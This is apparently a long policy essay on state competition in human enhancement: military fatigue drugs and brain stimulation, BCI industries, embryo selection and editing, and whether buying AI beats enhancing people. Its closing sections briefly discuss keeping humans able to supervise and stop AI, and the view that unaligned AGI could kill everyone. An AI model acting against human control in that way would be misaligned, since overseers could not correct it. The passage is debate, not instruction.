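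Both militaries come closest to enhancing healthy people when they try to counter fatigue. American aircrew can take dextroamphetamine or modafinil on long missions. The newest Chinese evidence comes from a November 2026 aerospace medicine conference in Xi'an. In Global Times' *New BCI and neuromodulation technologies help military pilots combat mental fatigue* (2026), Yang Liu of China's Air Force Medical University describes how pilots use breathing exercises and biofeedback to prepare for missions. Between or after flights, brief electrical stimulation through the skull can help them recover from mental fatigue.

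Global Times is a state newspaper, and its report gives no trial results or number of pilots. It is unclear whether squadrons use the stimulation routinely or researchers have only tried it. Earlier trials of weak stimulation give little reason to expect a large effect. The conference also featured an attention-training system that tracks pilots' eye movements and stress levels in a realistic setting and scores their performance. If it works, it is probably more useful than the stimulation, and it raises none of the same safety concerns.

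DARPA's *Alert WARfighter Enablement* (AWARE) programme aims to develop light-activated drugs that keep soldiers alert. A soldier would take the drug and wear a device that shines near-infrared light into her head, so the drug would act only on the brain circuits that the light reached. DARPA hopes to avoid the bad moods, addiction and lost sleep that amphetamines and other existing stimulants can cause.

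The Walter Reed Army Institute of Research hosted a review in June 2025, when the teams were still developing the product (WRAIR, 2025). *Researchers eye project to keep sleep-deprived warfighters alert*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes another DARPA idea, RESTORE, for troops who get only three hours of sleep a day. DARPA hadn't yet invited proposals when the article appeared.

All of these projects are meant to keep performance from falling. None has made a soldier think better than she would after a good night's sleep. Falling performance was also a problem for armies long before the present rivalry.

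China could be doing more than it discloses. It could easily keep a drug trial on a few hundred soldiers secret, so a small hidden trial is quite plausible. A large enhanced force is very unlikely, because an army that relied on implants would need surgeons, replacement parts, training courses and care for thousands of veterans, which would be much harder to hide.

In the assurance game, *p*, the probability of a rival programme, depends on what counts as a programme. It is close to 1 for both countries if research counts, but much lower if only units of enhanced soldiers do. A writer who cites Chinese papers on BCIs as a reason to enhance American troops is treating evidence of research as if it were evidence of enhanced units. A rival's research is a reason to do some research in return and to keep monitoring the rival. Hannas and colleagues recommend a programme to monitor Chinese BCI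 work through published sources.

### The contest over medical implants

The two countries are competing to build a BCI industry. In a strategy published in July 2025, China's government treated BCIs as a "future industry" alongside quantum technology and 6G and promised a secure and reliable industry by 2030, according to NSCEB. Officials also want China to have two or three globally influential BCI companies by then. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 lists BCIs among the industries China intends to build up.

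The implant that Chinese regulators approved in March 2026 is a medical device that lets people paralysed by spinal cord injuries grip things with a robotic glove. *China ramps up brain computer interface push* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China approved many brain-computer interfaces that year to try to compete with Neuralink. Hannas and colleagues had already found that NeuroXess was comparing its products with Neuralink's.

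American advocates now point to China in turn. In a September 2026 paper, NSCEB staff say that the United States has no comparable strategy and no implanted BCI on the market. The staff, whose views the commission hasn't necessarily adopted, present BCIs as a matter of national security, but most of their proposals are about getting devices to patients. Medicare, the public insurance program for older and disabled Americans, doesn't yet cover implanted BCIs, and regulators can take 12 to 18 months to review an application for a new type of high-risk device. The staff want BCIs included in a scheme that could cut the wait between approval and Medicare coverage from about a year to two months, which would help people with paralysis much sooner than it would help soldiers.

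The evidence for this commercial and medical contest is strong, because both sides describe it openly and Chinese regulators have acted on it. It is less certain that each country is speeding up because of the other. China seems to be responding to an American company, while the United States has so far responded mainly with recommendations.

The contest is much less zero-sum than a military one. A paralysed American could benefit from a Chinese implant if American regulators approved it, and surgeons everywhere can learn from published trials. Some gains do come at the other country's expense, such as market share and control over technical standards. NSCEB also treats brain data as a strategic resource for developing AI. The two industries also depend on each other. BCI research relies heavily on monkeys, and China has historically been the leading source. American laboratories are short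 of them, partly because imports have been disrupted.

By comparison, the evidence for a race to enhance soldiers' minds is weak. Officials and strategists in each country cite the other, and both militaries pay for relevant research. But no published budget shows one side responding to the other, and the only enhancements in known military use are treatments for fatigue, which each military has reason to want regardless of what the other does.

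Medical advances could still lead to military uses. China has a policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the PLA draws on the work of universities and companies. Kania describes a local plan in Tianjin that called for research on brain-controlled unmanned systems and even automatic sniper rifles. In the United States, DARPA has helped lead BCI research for two decades, and Neurable sells its technology to consumers. An intelligence analyst who sees a better implant in a hospital therefore can't tell whether its developers intend it for soldiers. The developers themselves may not know whether soldiers will use it, if the military takes an interest only after the device has worked in patients.

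### Russia and Europe

The Belfer Center says that Russia lags behind both countries and that sanctions and limited funding have slowed even its powered combat suit project. Russian researchers are reportedly developing a BCI chip and still studying drugs and brain stimulation. In 2017 President Vladimir Putin said that genetic engineering might one day produce soldiers who fought without fear or pain, and that this could be worse than a nuclear bomb. Newspapers treated the remark as a prediction of super-soldiers. The Belfer Center suggests that Russia may prefer global rules to a race, which would make sense because Russia would probably lose one.

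Britain's Ministry of Defence ran competitions in 2021 for safe and ethical augmentation prototypes. NATO published a strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement in 2024, with principles for responsible use. The Belfer Center notes that human enhancement is also among the interests of the alliance's one-billion-euro innovation fund. None of this amounts to a crash programme, since the fund covers many other technologies and a competition for prototypes can end without the armed forces buying anything.

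Several European officials have argued that their rivals may observe fewer ethical limits than they do. The British and German planners wrote in 2021 that potential adversaries would not be bound by the same ethical and legal considerations. Florence Parly, France's armed forces minister, said in December 2020 that "not everyone has the same scruples" and that France must be prepared. She was presenting the opinion of a military ethics committee that had ruled out genetic enhancement but allowed research on other ways to augment soldiers.

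Officials can warn about the scruples of any secretive rival, and such warnings are hard to check. They support more spending whether or not the rival has a programme. China's record is also more mixed than these warnings suggest. Some Chinese schools tested headbands that measured pupils' concentration, but Hannas and colleagues report that the trials stopped after a backlash in the media. The science ministry's BCI guidelines are looser than many Western ethicists would like, but they require strict regulation.

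France's policy is a sensible response to this uncertainty. The ethics committee wanted research to continue partly so that French forces wouldn't fall behind, but it rejected any enhancement that would threaten a soldier's free will or return to civilian life. France can therefore study what its rivals are doing and copy a drug or device that proves useful, without enhancing its own soldiers first.

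## Why has no state raced to select or edit embryos for intelligence?

As of December 2026, no government is known to be selecting or editing embryos to make its citizens more intelligent. A state could be hiding a small trial, because a few dozen selected children would look like any others, but it could hardly hide a programme large enough to affect its power. In the United States, selecting 5% of births would mean about 185,000 babies a year. That is nearly twice the 96,000 babies born there through IVF in 2023 (Undark, *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, 2026).

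Singapore probably came closer than any other modern government in 1984, though its policy didn't involve embryos. Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew believed that intelligence was mostly inherited, and he worried that educated women were having too few children for a country that depended on talent. His government gave the children of graduate mothers with large families priority in choosing schools. It also offered poor women with little education S$10,000 to be sterilised after one or two children. The ruling party's share of the vote fell from 78% to 65% that December, partly because of this policy, and the government dropped the school priority the next year. There is no sign that Singapore's neighbours felt they had to adopt similar policies.

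### The predicted race

In *The designer baby debate could start a war*, Jamie Metzl thinks a country that banned embryo selection and genetic enhancement would need a police state to keep enhanced genes out. It would have to test everyone who entered, but the tests couldn't identify an enhanced person without a record of that person's genome from before the changes. Border officials would also have to give women pregnancy tests and try to guess whether any embryos had been altered, perhaps with a lie detector.

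The leader then has three options. She can accept that her country will gradually fall behind. She can give in as talented people leave, parents hear about cleverer children abroad, and generals worry about enhanced enemies. Or she can try to stop other countries by persuasion, sanctions or even war. Metzl doesn't think countries can avoid these pressures, because competition has driven evolution for almost four billion years.

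The police state in this story comes from a wish for genetic purity, which has little to do with competition. A government that only wants to stop its clinics from altering embryos can tolerate some parents going abroad, because a few selected children would hardly change the national average. Embryo selection also introduces no foreign genes to keep out, since the child has only variants its parents already carried. Metzl also leaves out a fourth option, which is to wait and copy the technology if the enhanced children turn out well.

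Others have compared the danger to the nuclear arms race. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Genetic Enhancement as Mutually Assured Destruction* reproduces a passage that predicts that once one country starts to enhance its children, "others will immediately set out to keep pace". The passage proposes a "Genetic Heritage Safeguard Treaty" to prevent this.

In April 2024 The Hastings Center published *How to Avoid a Genetic Arms Race*, a warning by the political scientist Yelena Biberman and the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno. It is mostly about weapons, such as engineered viruses and attacks on crops. It mentions enhancement only in passing, but cites a 2020 Chinese military textbook that discusses "specific ethnic genetic attacks". A new pathogen could do enormous damage within weeks, so a government has far more reason to fear a rival's secret work on one than a rival's fertility clinics.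 Biberman's earlier article, *The Technologies and International Politics of Genetic Warfare* (2021), examines whether a state would do better to reveal such weapons or keep them for a surprise attack, which selecting or editing embryos could not provide.

### The BGI study

Around 2013, many people outside China came to believe that the race had begun. BGI, a large Chinese genomics company, was looking for genetic variants that were more common in people with exceptionally high intelligence than in the general population. It was studying the DNA of about two thousand such people, many of them American. The British geneticist Robert Plomin supplied many of the samples, and Steve Hsu, who later co-founded Genomic Prediction, advised the project.

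The study read the DNA of adults, and its members described it as basic research. The American psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who had given his own DNA to the study, believed it was part of a Chinese plan to raise the nation's intelligence. *Vice* magazine interviewed him under the headline "China Is Engineering Genius Babies".

The study was also too small to support an embryo programme. In 2013 another, international team published a genetic study of education in more than 126,000 people, and its best genetic score explained only about 2% of the variation in education or cognitive ability. By the formula given earlier, choosing the best of ten embryos with that score would have gained at most 2.3 IQ points. BGI hoped to make up for its small sample by studying extreme cases, which does help. Plomin's group later used this approach with 1,238 Americans whose IQs averaged about 170, and the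 resulting score explained 1.6% of the variation in ordinary people.

BGI's own project seems to have faded away without a major published result, but it is still cited as evidence of Chinese intentions. In his 2025 New Atlantis article *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming*, Bill Drexel mentions it alongside a Chinese five-year plan that aimed to "improve the quality of the birth population". He adds that BGI's president forbids employees to have children with birth defects. These facts are disturbing, but the president's rule is about disease, and Chinese officials commonly use "population quality" to refer to health and schooling as well as the prevention of birth defects. Drexel names no state programme to select embryos for intelligence.

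### He Jiankui's edited babies

Chinese scientists reported the first editing of human embryos in 2015, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. In *Has the Genetic Arms Race Begun?*, Metzl saw this as more evidence that a genetic revolution with national security implications was under way. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. A third edited child was born in 2019.

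He Jiankui had tried to disable a gene called *CCR5*, which HIV uses to enter cells. The fathers had HIV, but clinics could already wash sperm to prevent them from passing it on. One twin appeared to have an unedited copy of the gene, so she probably wasn't protected.

Some people suspected that the edit was meant to enhance the twins' brains, because researchers had found in 2016 that mice without the gene had better memories. When a scientist asked He Jiankui about this at the Hong Kong summit where he presented his work, he said he knew of the mouse study but opposed editing for enhancement. Nobody has shown that the edit makes people more intelligent.

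The Chinese state's reaction doesn't fit a secret national programme very well. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, praised the experiment as a "splendid triumph", according to The New Atlantis, but the praise soon disappeared from its website. Investigators concluded that He Jiankui had raised his own funds and evaded supervision, although the medical news site STAT later reported on documents that listed government bodies as funders. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him three million yuan. It also convicted two colleagues.

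China then tightened its rules. Since March 2021, implanting an edited or cloned human embryo has been a crime there, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. In July 2024 the government also banned clinical research on editing the human germline, meaning eggs, sperm and embryos (Genetic Literacy Project, *‘Irresponsible’: China bans clinical research on germline human gene editing*, 2024). He Jiankui is out of prison and continues to study gene editing without government support, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), a summary of a talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely.

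Even if officials knew about the experiment beforehand, they responded to the scandal by making further experiments harder. No other government is known to have started an embryo programme in response, though any that believed China had taken the lead would have had a strong reason to.

### What the law allows

*Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a 2020 survey by the Center for Genetics and Society, is the most thorough count of national rules on heritable editing. It reports that 75 of the 106 countries surveyed prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions. None permitted it, but 28 had no relevant policy and three had unclear rules. The survey counted guidelines as well as laws, and guidelines can be much easier to change or ignore.

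No country had explicitly legalised heritable editing by November 2026, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). South Africa's health research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient groups objected. The council is now consulting the public.

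Japan tightened its rules in July 2026, when its parliament passed a law against "designer babies", according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). The law punishes anyone who transfers an edited embryo into a woman or an animal to produce a child, according to *ゲノム編集 当事者参画を* (2026) in しんぶん赤旗, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper.

The American ban is less secure. For about a decade, a clause in Congress's annual spending bills has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. If Congress left the clause out one year, companies could apply to run them. NPR (2025) reported that some observers thought the Trump administration's support for deregulation and IVF could lead to a change.

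The rules on embryo selection vary by country. No federal law in the United States restricts the traits for which parents may test their embryos, so companies can sell predictions of intelligence there. Britain, France and Germany allow embryo testing mainly to avoid serious inherited disease, and China also requires a medical reason. These limits are hard to enforce once parents have their embryos' genetic data. In December 2025 *The Guardian* reported that some British couples were sending the data to an American company, which ranked the embryos by predicted IQ.

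### Companies and parents

In the United States, private companies have pushed harder for genetic enhancement than the government has. Nucleus Genomics promises to help parents "have your best baby" and charges $9,999 to analyse embryos for more than 30 diseases and traits, including IQ, eye colour and baldness. Over 165 clinics worldwide offer the service, according to 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese report based on the *Financial Times*. Drexel mentions that Heliospect Genomics has also offered to screen for intelligence.

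Herasight also sells embryo screening. Fechtel's *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (2026) accuses such companies of pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Many parents would need little persuasion. Dolan's *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (2026) reports a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits.

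Companies that want to edit embryos have had more trouble. Bootstrap Bio, which openly hoped to increase intelligence, closed in late 2025 because it couldn't raise more money. Manhattan Genomics dissolved after a dispute between its founders. Neither had announced a scientific breakthrough. Preventive has raised nearly $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and says it will first establish whether editing can safely prevent disease. Nucleus is paying for research on germline editing at Columbia University and hopes eventually to sell the technology.

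Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, started Origin Genomics in March 2026 to correct severe inherited diseases, and promised to operate only in the United States. When an interviewer asked whether she would always oppose enhancement, Tie said that "the technology is not ready for that" and described a strong gut reaction, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint*.

The medical market for embryo editing may be too small to satisfy investors, which would give companies a commercial reason to look for customers who want enhancement. Parents who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can usually test their embryos and choose an unaffected one. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that, across 19 single-gene disorders, fewer than a dozen American births a year would be to couples who couldn't do this. Max Berry, a biologist who co-founded Nucleostream, told a 2025 meeting in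 Berkeley that germline modification was "only for enhancement", and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies.

Some companies have considered moving abroad. Berry thought a well-funded team could implant edited embryos in another country within 12 to 24 months. Bootstrap Bio had considered trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive was looking at the United Arab Emirates. A government might welcome such a company just for the fees, as McIntosh anticipated. Hosting one would do more to attract foreign customers than to change the balance of power.

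### Why governments have held back

One reason is that states have had little time. The first baby chosen with polygenic scores was born in 2020, and companies began openly selling intelligence scores for embryos only a few years later. Governments often take that long to decide whether to pay for an ordinary medical test, so their restraint so far is weak evidence about what they will do over the next thirty years.

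The small size of the gains explains why governments don't fear one another's clinics, but it doesn't fully explain why none has offered selection to its own citizens. If the American government paid Nucleus's price for each of the 96,000 babies born through IVF in a year, it would spend a little under $1 billion. If each baby came from the highest-scoring of five embryos, and the score explained 10% of the variation in IQ even between siblings, the children would gain an average of 3.9 IQ points. The national average for that year's births would rise by only a tenth of a point.

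Per child, though, this would be quite good value. A large review published in 2018 found that an extra year of schooling raises IQ by about one to five points, and a year at an American public school costs more than $15,000. School also teaches children to read, and selection would probably raise IQ by less than the calculation suggests. But if intelligence were the only consideration, some government might have run a pilot.

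Such a programme is unattractive to most politicians because those who fund it will have left office long before the children start work. But delay can't be the whole explanation. Governments adopt other policies that take decades to show results, such as building schools and planting forests, and China restricted most couples to one child for 35 years. A ruling party that expects to stay in power also has more reason than an elected president to wait for the results.

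Fear of eugenics better explains why governments haven't tried even a cheap programme. During the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many because officials considered them feeble-minded, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 before it began killing disabled people. In *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, Ball (2026) calls commercial selection eugenics as well. A state programme would be easier to criticise in this way, because officials would have to decide which children they preferred. In a Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries in 2019 and 2020, a median of 82% of people considered editing a baby for intelligence a misuse of technology.

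Public opinion doesn't explain every case. India was the exception in the Pew survey, with 64% in favour, yet it has no known programme either. China's government has forced women to have abortions and sterilisations, so moral objections alone might not stop it. Even so, China changed the name of its 1994 Eugenics and Health Protection Law after foreign criticism. Many governments pay for prenatal tests for Down syndrome, so they don't object to all genetic selection, but they seem to object to choosing among healthy embryos by rank.

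Medical risk alone would be reason enough not to edit embryos. An edit can change the wrong part of the genome or reach only some of an embryo's cells. Doctors can remove and test a few cells, but testing all of them would destroy the embryo. In a 2020 study described in Undark, nearly nine in ten cells showed signs of unintended edits. A newer method, prime editing, has reduced one kind of error to less than one in 500 edits in ordinary body cells.

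An error rate of one per 500 edits is reassuring if the aim is to correct one gene, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. Suppose each edit added 0.2 IQ points, which is generous for most common variants. A gain of 10 points would take 50 edits, and at that error rate about one embryo in ten would contain at least one error. If each edit worked 90% of the time, only about one embryo in 200 would have all 50. Scientists would also have to know which variants cause differences in intelligence, and they often can't identify these from a polygenic score.

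Medical risk explains much less of why states haven't raced to select embryos, because selection doesn't alter the embryo. IVF has some risks for the mother, but hundreds of thousands of women accept them every year. Selection may have side effects for the child, since genetic variants associated with more education are also associated with a slightly higher risk of bipolar disorder. A government could account for this by screening for both.

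Law gives doctors and companies a strong reason to hold back, but it only weakly explains why governments do, because governments make the laws. A ban on editing does make a secret programme riskier, since officials would have to break rules they enforce on others. But American law barely restricts embryo selection, and the US government still hasn't started a selection programme.

The best explanation therefore differs by method. Nobody knows how to edit an embryo safely for intelligence. Selection is possible, but it would raise intelligence too little to alarm a rival, and most governments would find it too politically embarrassing to try for the benefits alone. Neither explanation assumes that governments trusted one another.

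### If the gains were larger

If states have held back because the gains are small, better technology could end that restraint. Drexel discusses in vitro gametogenesis, which turns ordinary body cells into eggs or sperm and has produced healthy mice. If it worked in humans, parents could choose from hundreds of embryos without the mother undergoing egg collection. Shulman and Bostrom consider repeating selection over several generations of cells in a laboratory, which could in theory produce much larger gains before any child was born.

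A rival could judge whether this worked when the first children were about eight, rather than waiting twenty years, because intelligence tests at that age predict adult scores fairly well. A country that began its own programme then would be about nine age groups behind, instead of the twenty in the earlier example. That is still a substantial gap if every child in the leading country gains 15 points, but the wait gives the rival time to check that the children are healthy.

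Parents would probably put pressure on governments with such a technology before generals did. Parents who saw other people's selected children doing much better at school would want the same for their own, which would make Metzl's second option, a country giving up its ban, much more plausible. Ben Hurlbut, a scholar of science and society at Arizona State University, expects that many parents would reluctantly enhance a child because they felt responsible for the child's future.

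If embryo selection became cheap and safe and raised IQ by 15 points, at least some countries would probably stop holding back. The United States would be the most likely to do so, because it would not have to repeal a law first. But if the federal government paid for the procedure because voters wanted it, this would be closer to public funding for IVF than to an arms race, unless China and the United States began reacting to each other's programmes.

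### Could states check on one another?

An agreement not to edit embryos would be easier to verify than an agreement not to select them, but only if inspectors could compare children with their parents. Every child has about 70 mutations that neither parent carried. These occur almost at random, so they rarely fall at any particular site. Suppose inspectors had a list of 1,000 sites where a state might edit for intelligence. At typical mutation rates, only about one unedited child in 40,000 would have a new mutation at any of them. A child with new variants at ten of these sites would almost certainly have been edited.

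Metzl points out that a careful edit could be impossible to detect without the parents' DNA, because it might copy a variant that many people have naturally. Careless editing can be more obvious. He Jiankui's edits produced changes to *CCR5* that didn't match the well-known natural variant, and finding different versions of an edit across one person's cells would also be suspicious.

Selection leaves no such trace in an individual, because the parents could have conceived the same child naturally. About 6% of children conceived without selection have a polygenic score as far above their parents' average as a typical embryo chosen from ten. Selection would show up in a group, though, because the chance of ten families all naturally having children with scores that high is less than one in a million. To detect a programme that used selection in 5% of a country's births, inspectors would need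 a random sample of about 1,500 families and a good guess at which score the state was using.

Few states would let foreign inspectors collect their citizens' DNA. Biberman and Moreno describe a 2024 US executive order intended to stop "countries of concern" from obtaining Americans' genetic data, and China also restricts access to its citizens' DNA. Athletes give samples as a condition of competing, but families have no comparable reason to give inspectors their genomes. Inspecting fertility clinics would be less intrusive. A clinic's records could show whether it had ranked embryos for intelligence, unless the state had falsified the records.

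Existing agreements include no such inspections. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on human rights and medicine in force since 1999, bans genome changes intended to pass to descendants. It binds 29 countries, and a detailed review upheld the ban, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022). Britain, Germany, the United States, Russia and China are not parties. The treaty is good evidence that countries can agree on a ban, but it has never been tested by two rivals that both wanted to edit embryos.

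UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers devices that measure or alter the brain, and asks governments to protect people's mental privacy and freedom of thought. The recommendation isn't binding, though it could influence how states use brain-computer interfaces. It wouldn't prevent a race in genetic selection, because it doesn't deal with embryos.

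Scientists have also proposed pauses. In 2019 a group that included Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing, called for countries to forbid clinical germline editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and then decide for themselves. In May 2025 three organisations for gene and cell therapy proposed a ten-year moratorium. Such a pause requires little trust between governments while nobody can edit safely, and it gives them time to agree on rules before the technology becomes valuable. The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024) summarises work by the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who thinks stronger international frameworks could prevent national rules from diverging in troublesome ways.

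A government could handle much of the problem without a treaty. In a 2015 paper, the philosophers Christopher Gyngell and Thomas Douglas argued that parents, like the exam candidates described earlier, can each choose sensibly and still leave society worse off. Selecting for height could have this effect, and if everyone selects the same immune genes, a single disease could threaten the whole population. Some choices about cognitive traits could cause similar problems. When the competition is between parents, their government can limit it from outside. It could restrict the traits that clinics may select, or pay for poorer families to use the same tests as richer ones. Parents who could afford to travel abroad would still avoid some of the limits, but a country could protect other parents from most of the pressure to compete without stopping everyone who travels.

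## Does AI make human enhancement more urgent or less useful?

A government that wants more good thinking can now buy AI instead of enhancing its citizens. Some people conclude that humans must enhance themselves to keep up with AI, while others conclude that enhancement is now pointless. A few want smarter humans because they doubt that anyone alive is smart enough to make advanced AI safe.

### Merging with AI

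Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016, and his stated reason is competition with AI, not with other people. In Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he says gorillas and chimpanzees now live in small habitats because humans became much smarter, and he thinks the same could happen to us. He proposes "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024), he says the problem is slow communication. By his estimate, a person puts out less than one bit per second, averaged over a day, while an AI could manage terabits. He compares an AI dealing with a human to someone talking to a tree. Neuralink is supposed to make this communication faster.

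Others in the industry have similar hopes. Sam Altman wrote in 2017 that a merger with machines was probably humanity's best-case scenario, and he later co-founded a brain-computer interface company called Merge Labs. *The Merge*, Vance's November 2026 profile of Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, says Silicon Valley uses "the merge" to mean the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Arbaugh is paralysed from the neck down, and so far his implant only lets him move a cursor by thinking.

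A much faster link would help with some tasks. Musk expects a Neuralink user to beat a professional gamer within a few years, as Ma (2024) reports in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*. That is plausible because many games reward quick reactions, but a program connected directly to the game would avoid the brain's delay entirely.

In most intellectual work, communication takes only a small part of the time. Suppose an analyst spends one hour of a ten-hour job typing and reading the screen, and nine hours thinking. An instant link would cut the job to nine hours and raise her output by 11%. An AI that did the whole job in an hour would still be nine times as fast as she is with the link. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, even when typing or playing a fast video game. (Musk's figure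 is lower because he averages over the hours when a person is asleep or silent.) If Zheng and Meister are right, a person would use almost none of a terabit link's capacity.

In the years after computers overtook the best human chess players, a person working with a chess program could often beat the program alone. As the programs improved, the human partner had less to add, and a faster way to enter moves would not have changed that. An implant could avoid this problem by letting an AI do the thinking, but a competitor could then run the same AI without the surgery.

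Musk's argument is stronger as a case for keeping control of AI. A faster link might let someone supervising an AI stop it sooner. But she would first have to understand what it was doing, and that again depends on how fast she thinks.

An implant might also give its user an edge over a colleague who works with the same AI by keyboard. That edge would create the familiar indirect pressure between people, though few would have brain surgery for an 11% gain. Humans and AI aren't racing each other, because AI companies aren't speeding up in response to Neuralink. According to the news site Aigazine, Musk himself expects superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual work) to arrive with or without brain implants.

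### Buying machine thinking instead

A selected embryo takes about two decades to become a researcher, and AI is improving much faster than that. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, a little over six more doublings would bring them to a working year, about 2,000 hours, in under two years. A child from an embryo selected today would then be about one.

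The trend might not continue, and the measurements are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At METR's pace, an error that large equals only about four months of progress, so it hardly affects the comparison with embryos.

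A more serious objection, from Naam (2026) in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on their internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, his figures imply a horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, while an extrapolation from METR's measure gives nearly 27 hours. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters had predicted. Some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make AI look less reliable than it is, but the gap is too large to ignore.

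The table shows how long AI would take to reach year-long tasks from each starting point.

| Horizon now | Doubling time | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (METR, half the time) | 3.6 months | 1.9 years |
| 12 minutes (OpenAI, 80% of the time) | 3.6 months | 4 years |
| 12 minutes | 1 year | 13 years |
| 12 minutes | 18 months | 20 years |

Even from Naam's starting point, AI would reach that level before the child grew up unless its time horizon took longer than about 18 months to double, which is five times METR's figure.

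A research career still demands more than completing long software tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement in the METR update. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If judgement improves much more slowly than coding, there may still be work in the 2040s for people with unusually good judgement.

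AI already does a substantial share of the research inside AI companies. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the coding tasks for running finished models. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when a child born from an embryo selected today would be about six months old.

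METR has also studied Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this result because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

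AI is therefore very likely to produce results sooner than enhancement, but it isn't obviously cheaper. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and some used up to $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000, about sixty times what Nucleus charges to analyse a couple's embryos. But a government that buys AI gets the work this year and can cancel if it is poor, whereas embryo selection takes twenty years to produce a gain of a few IQ points. A power dividing its budget between AI and enhancement, as in Klerx's model, would have good reason to spend nearly all of it on AI.

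For a time, though, AI could make enhancement more valuable. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on work that AI can do and 20 on human judgement. An enhancer that saved one day of judgement would shorten the project by 1%. If AI cuts the 80 days to 8, the project takes 28 days, and the same enhancer shortens it by 3.6%. If AI later takes over the judgement too, the enhancer no longer saves any time.

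Only a fast method of enhancement could be useful in such a period. A drug could work quickly enough, but existing drugs do little for rested people. Soldiers are a partial exception, because armies will need to keep people awake for as long as people fly aircraft and stand watch.

### Cleverer people to make AI safe

According to Mother Jones (2026), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is a mathematician who once worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He now promotes genetic methods for raising intelligence. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can think flexibly and improve itself, and he expects it to kill everyone unless someone first solves alignment, the problem of giving an AI aims that are good for humans. He believes this problem is too hard for people as they are.

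Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, partly defers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the same institute. According to Benson-Tilsen, Yudkowsky thinks human intelligence amplification is perhaps the main way to escape the danger from AGI once the world has delayed it, because much smarter people might solve alignment.

The obvious objection is that cleverer people would also speed up AI research. Suppose AGI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 30. If enhanced researchers double the speed of both, AGI arrives in 10 years and the solution in 15, which is still too late. If they triple the speed of alignment work but make AI research only one and a half times as fast, the solution takes 10 years and AGI about 13. Enhancement therefore has to speed up alignment work considerably more than it speeds up AI research.

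Benson-Tilsen argues that people trying to build AGI can fail, learn from the failure and try again, while people trying to make it safe may get only one attempt, because a failure would kill everyone who could have learned from it. Trial and error can therefore replace insight in AI research but not in alignment. This is a good argument if a single failure really would be fatal. It is weaker if researchers can learn most of what they need from earlier, less dangerous systems.

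His other replies are less convincing. He accepts that many clever people now go into AI research, but says that changing this is a hard problem that needs more brainpower. That may be true, but it doesn't show that enhanced people would choose to work on it. He also expects sufficiently clever AI researchers to see the danger and stop. But many of today's researchers are already very clever and haven't stopped, and he concedes that intelligent people can deceive themselves.

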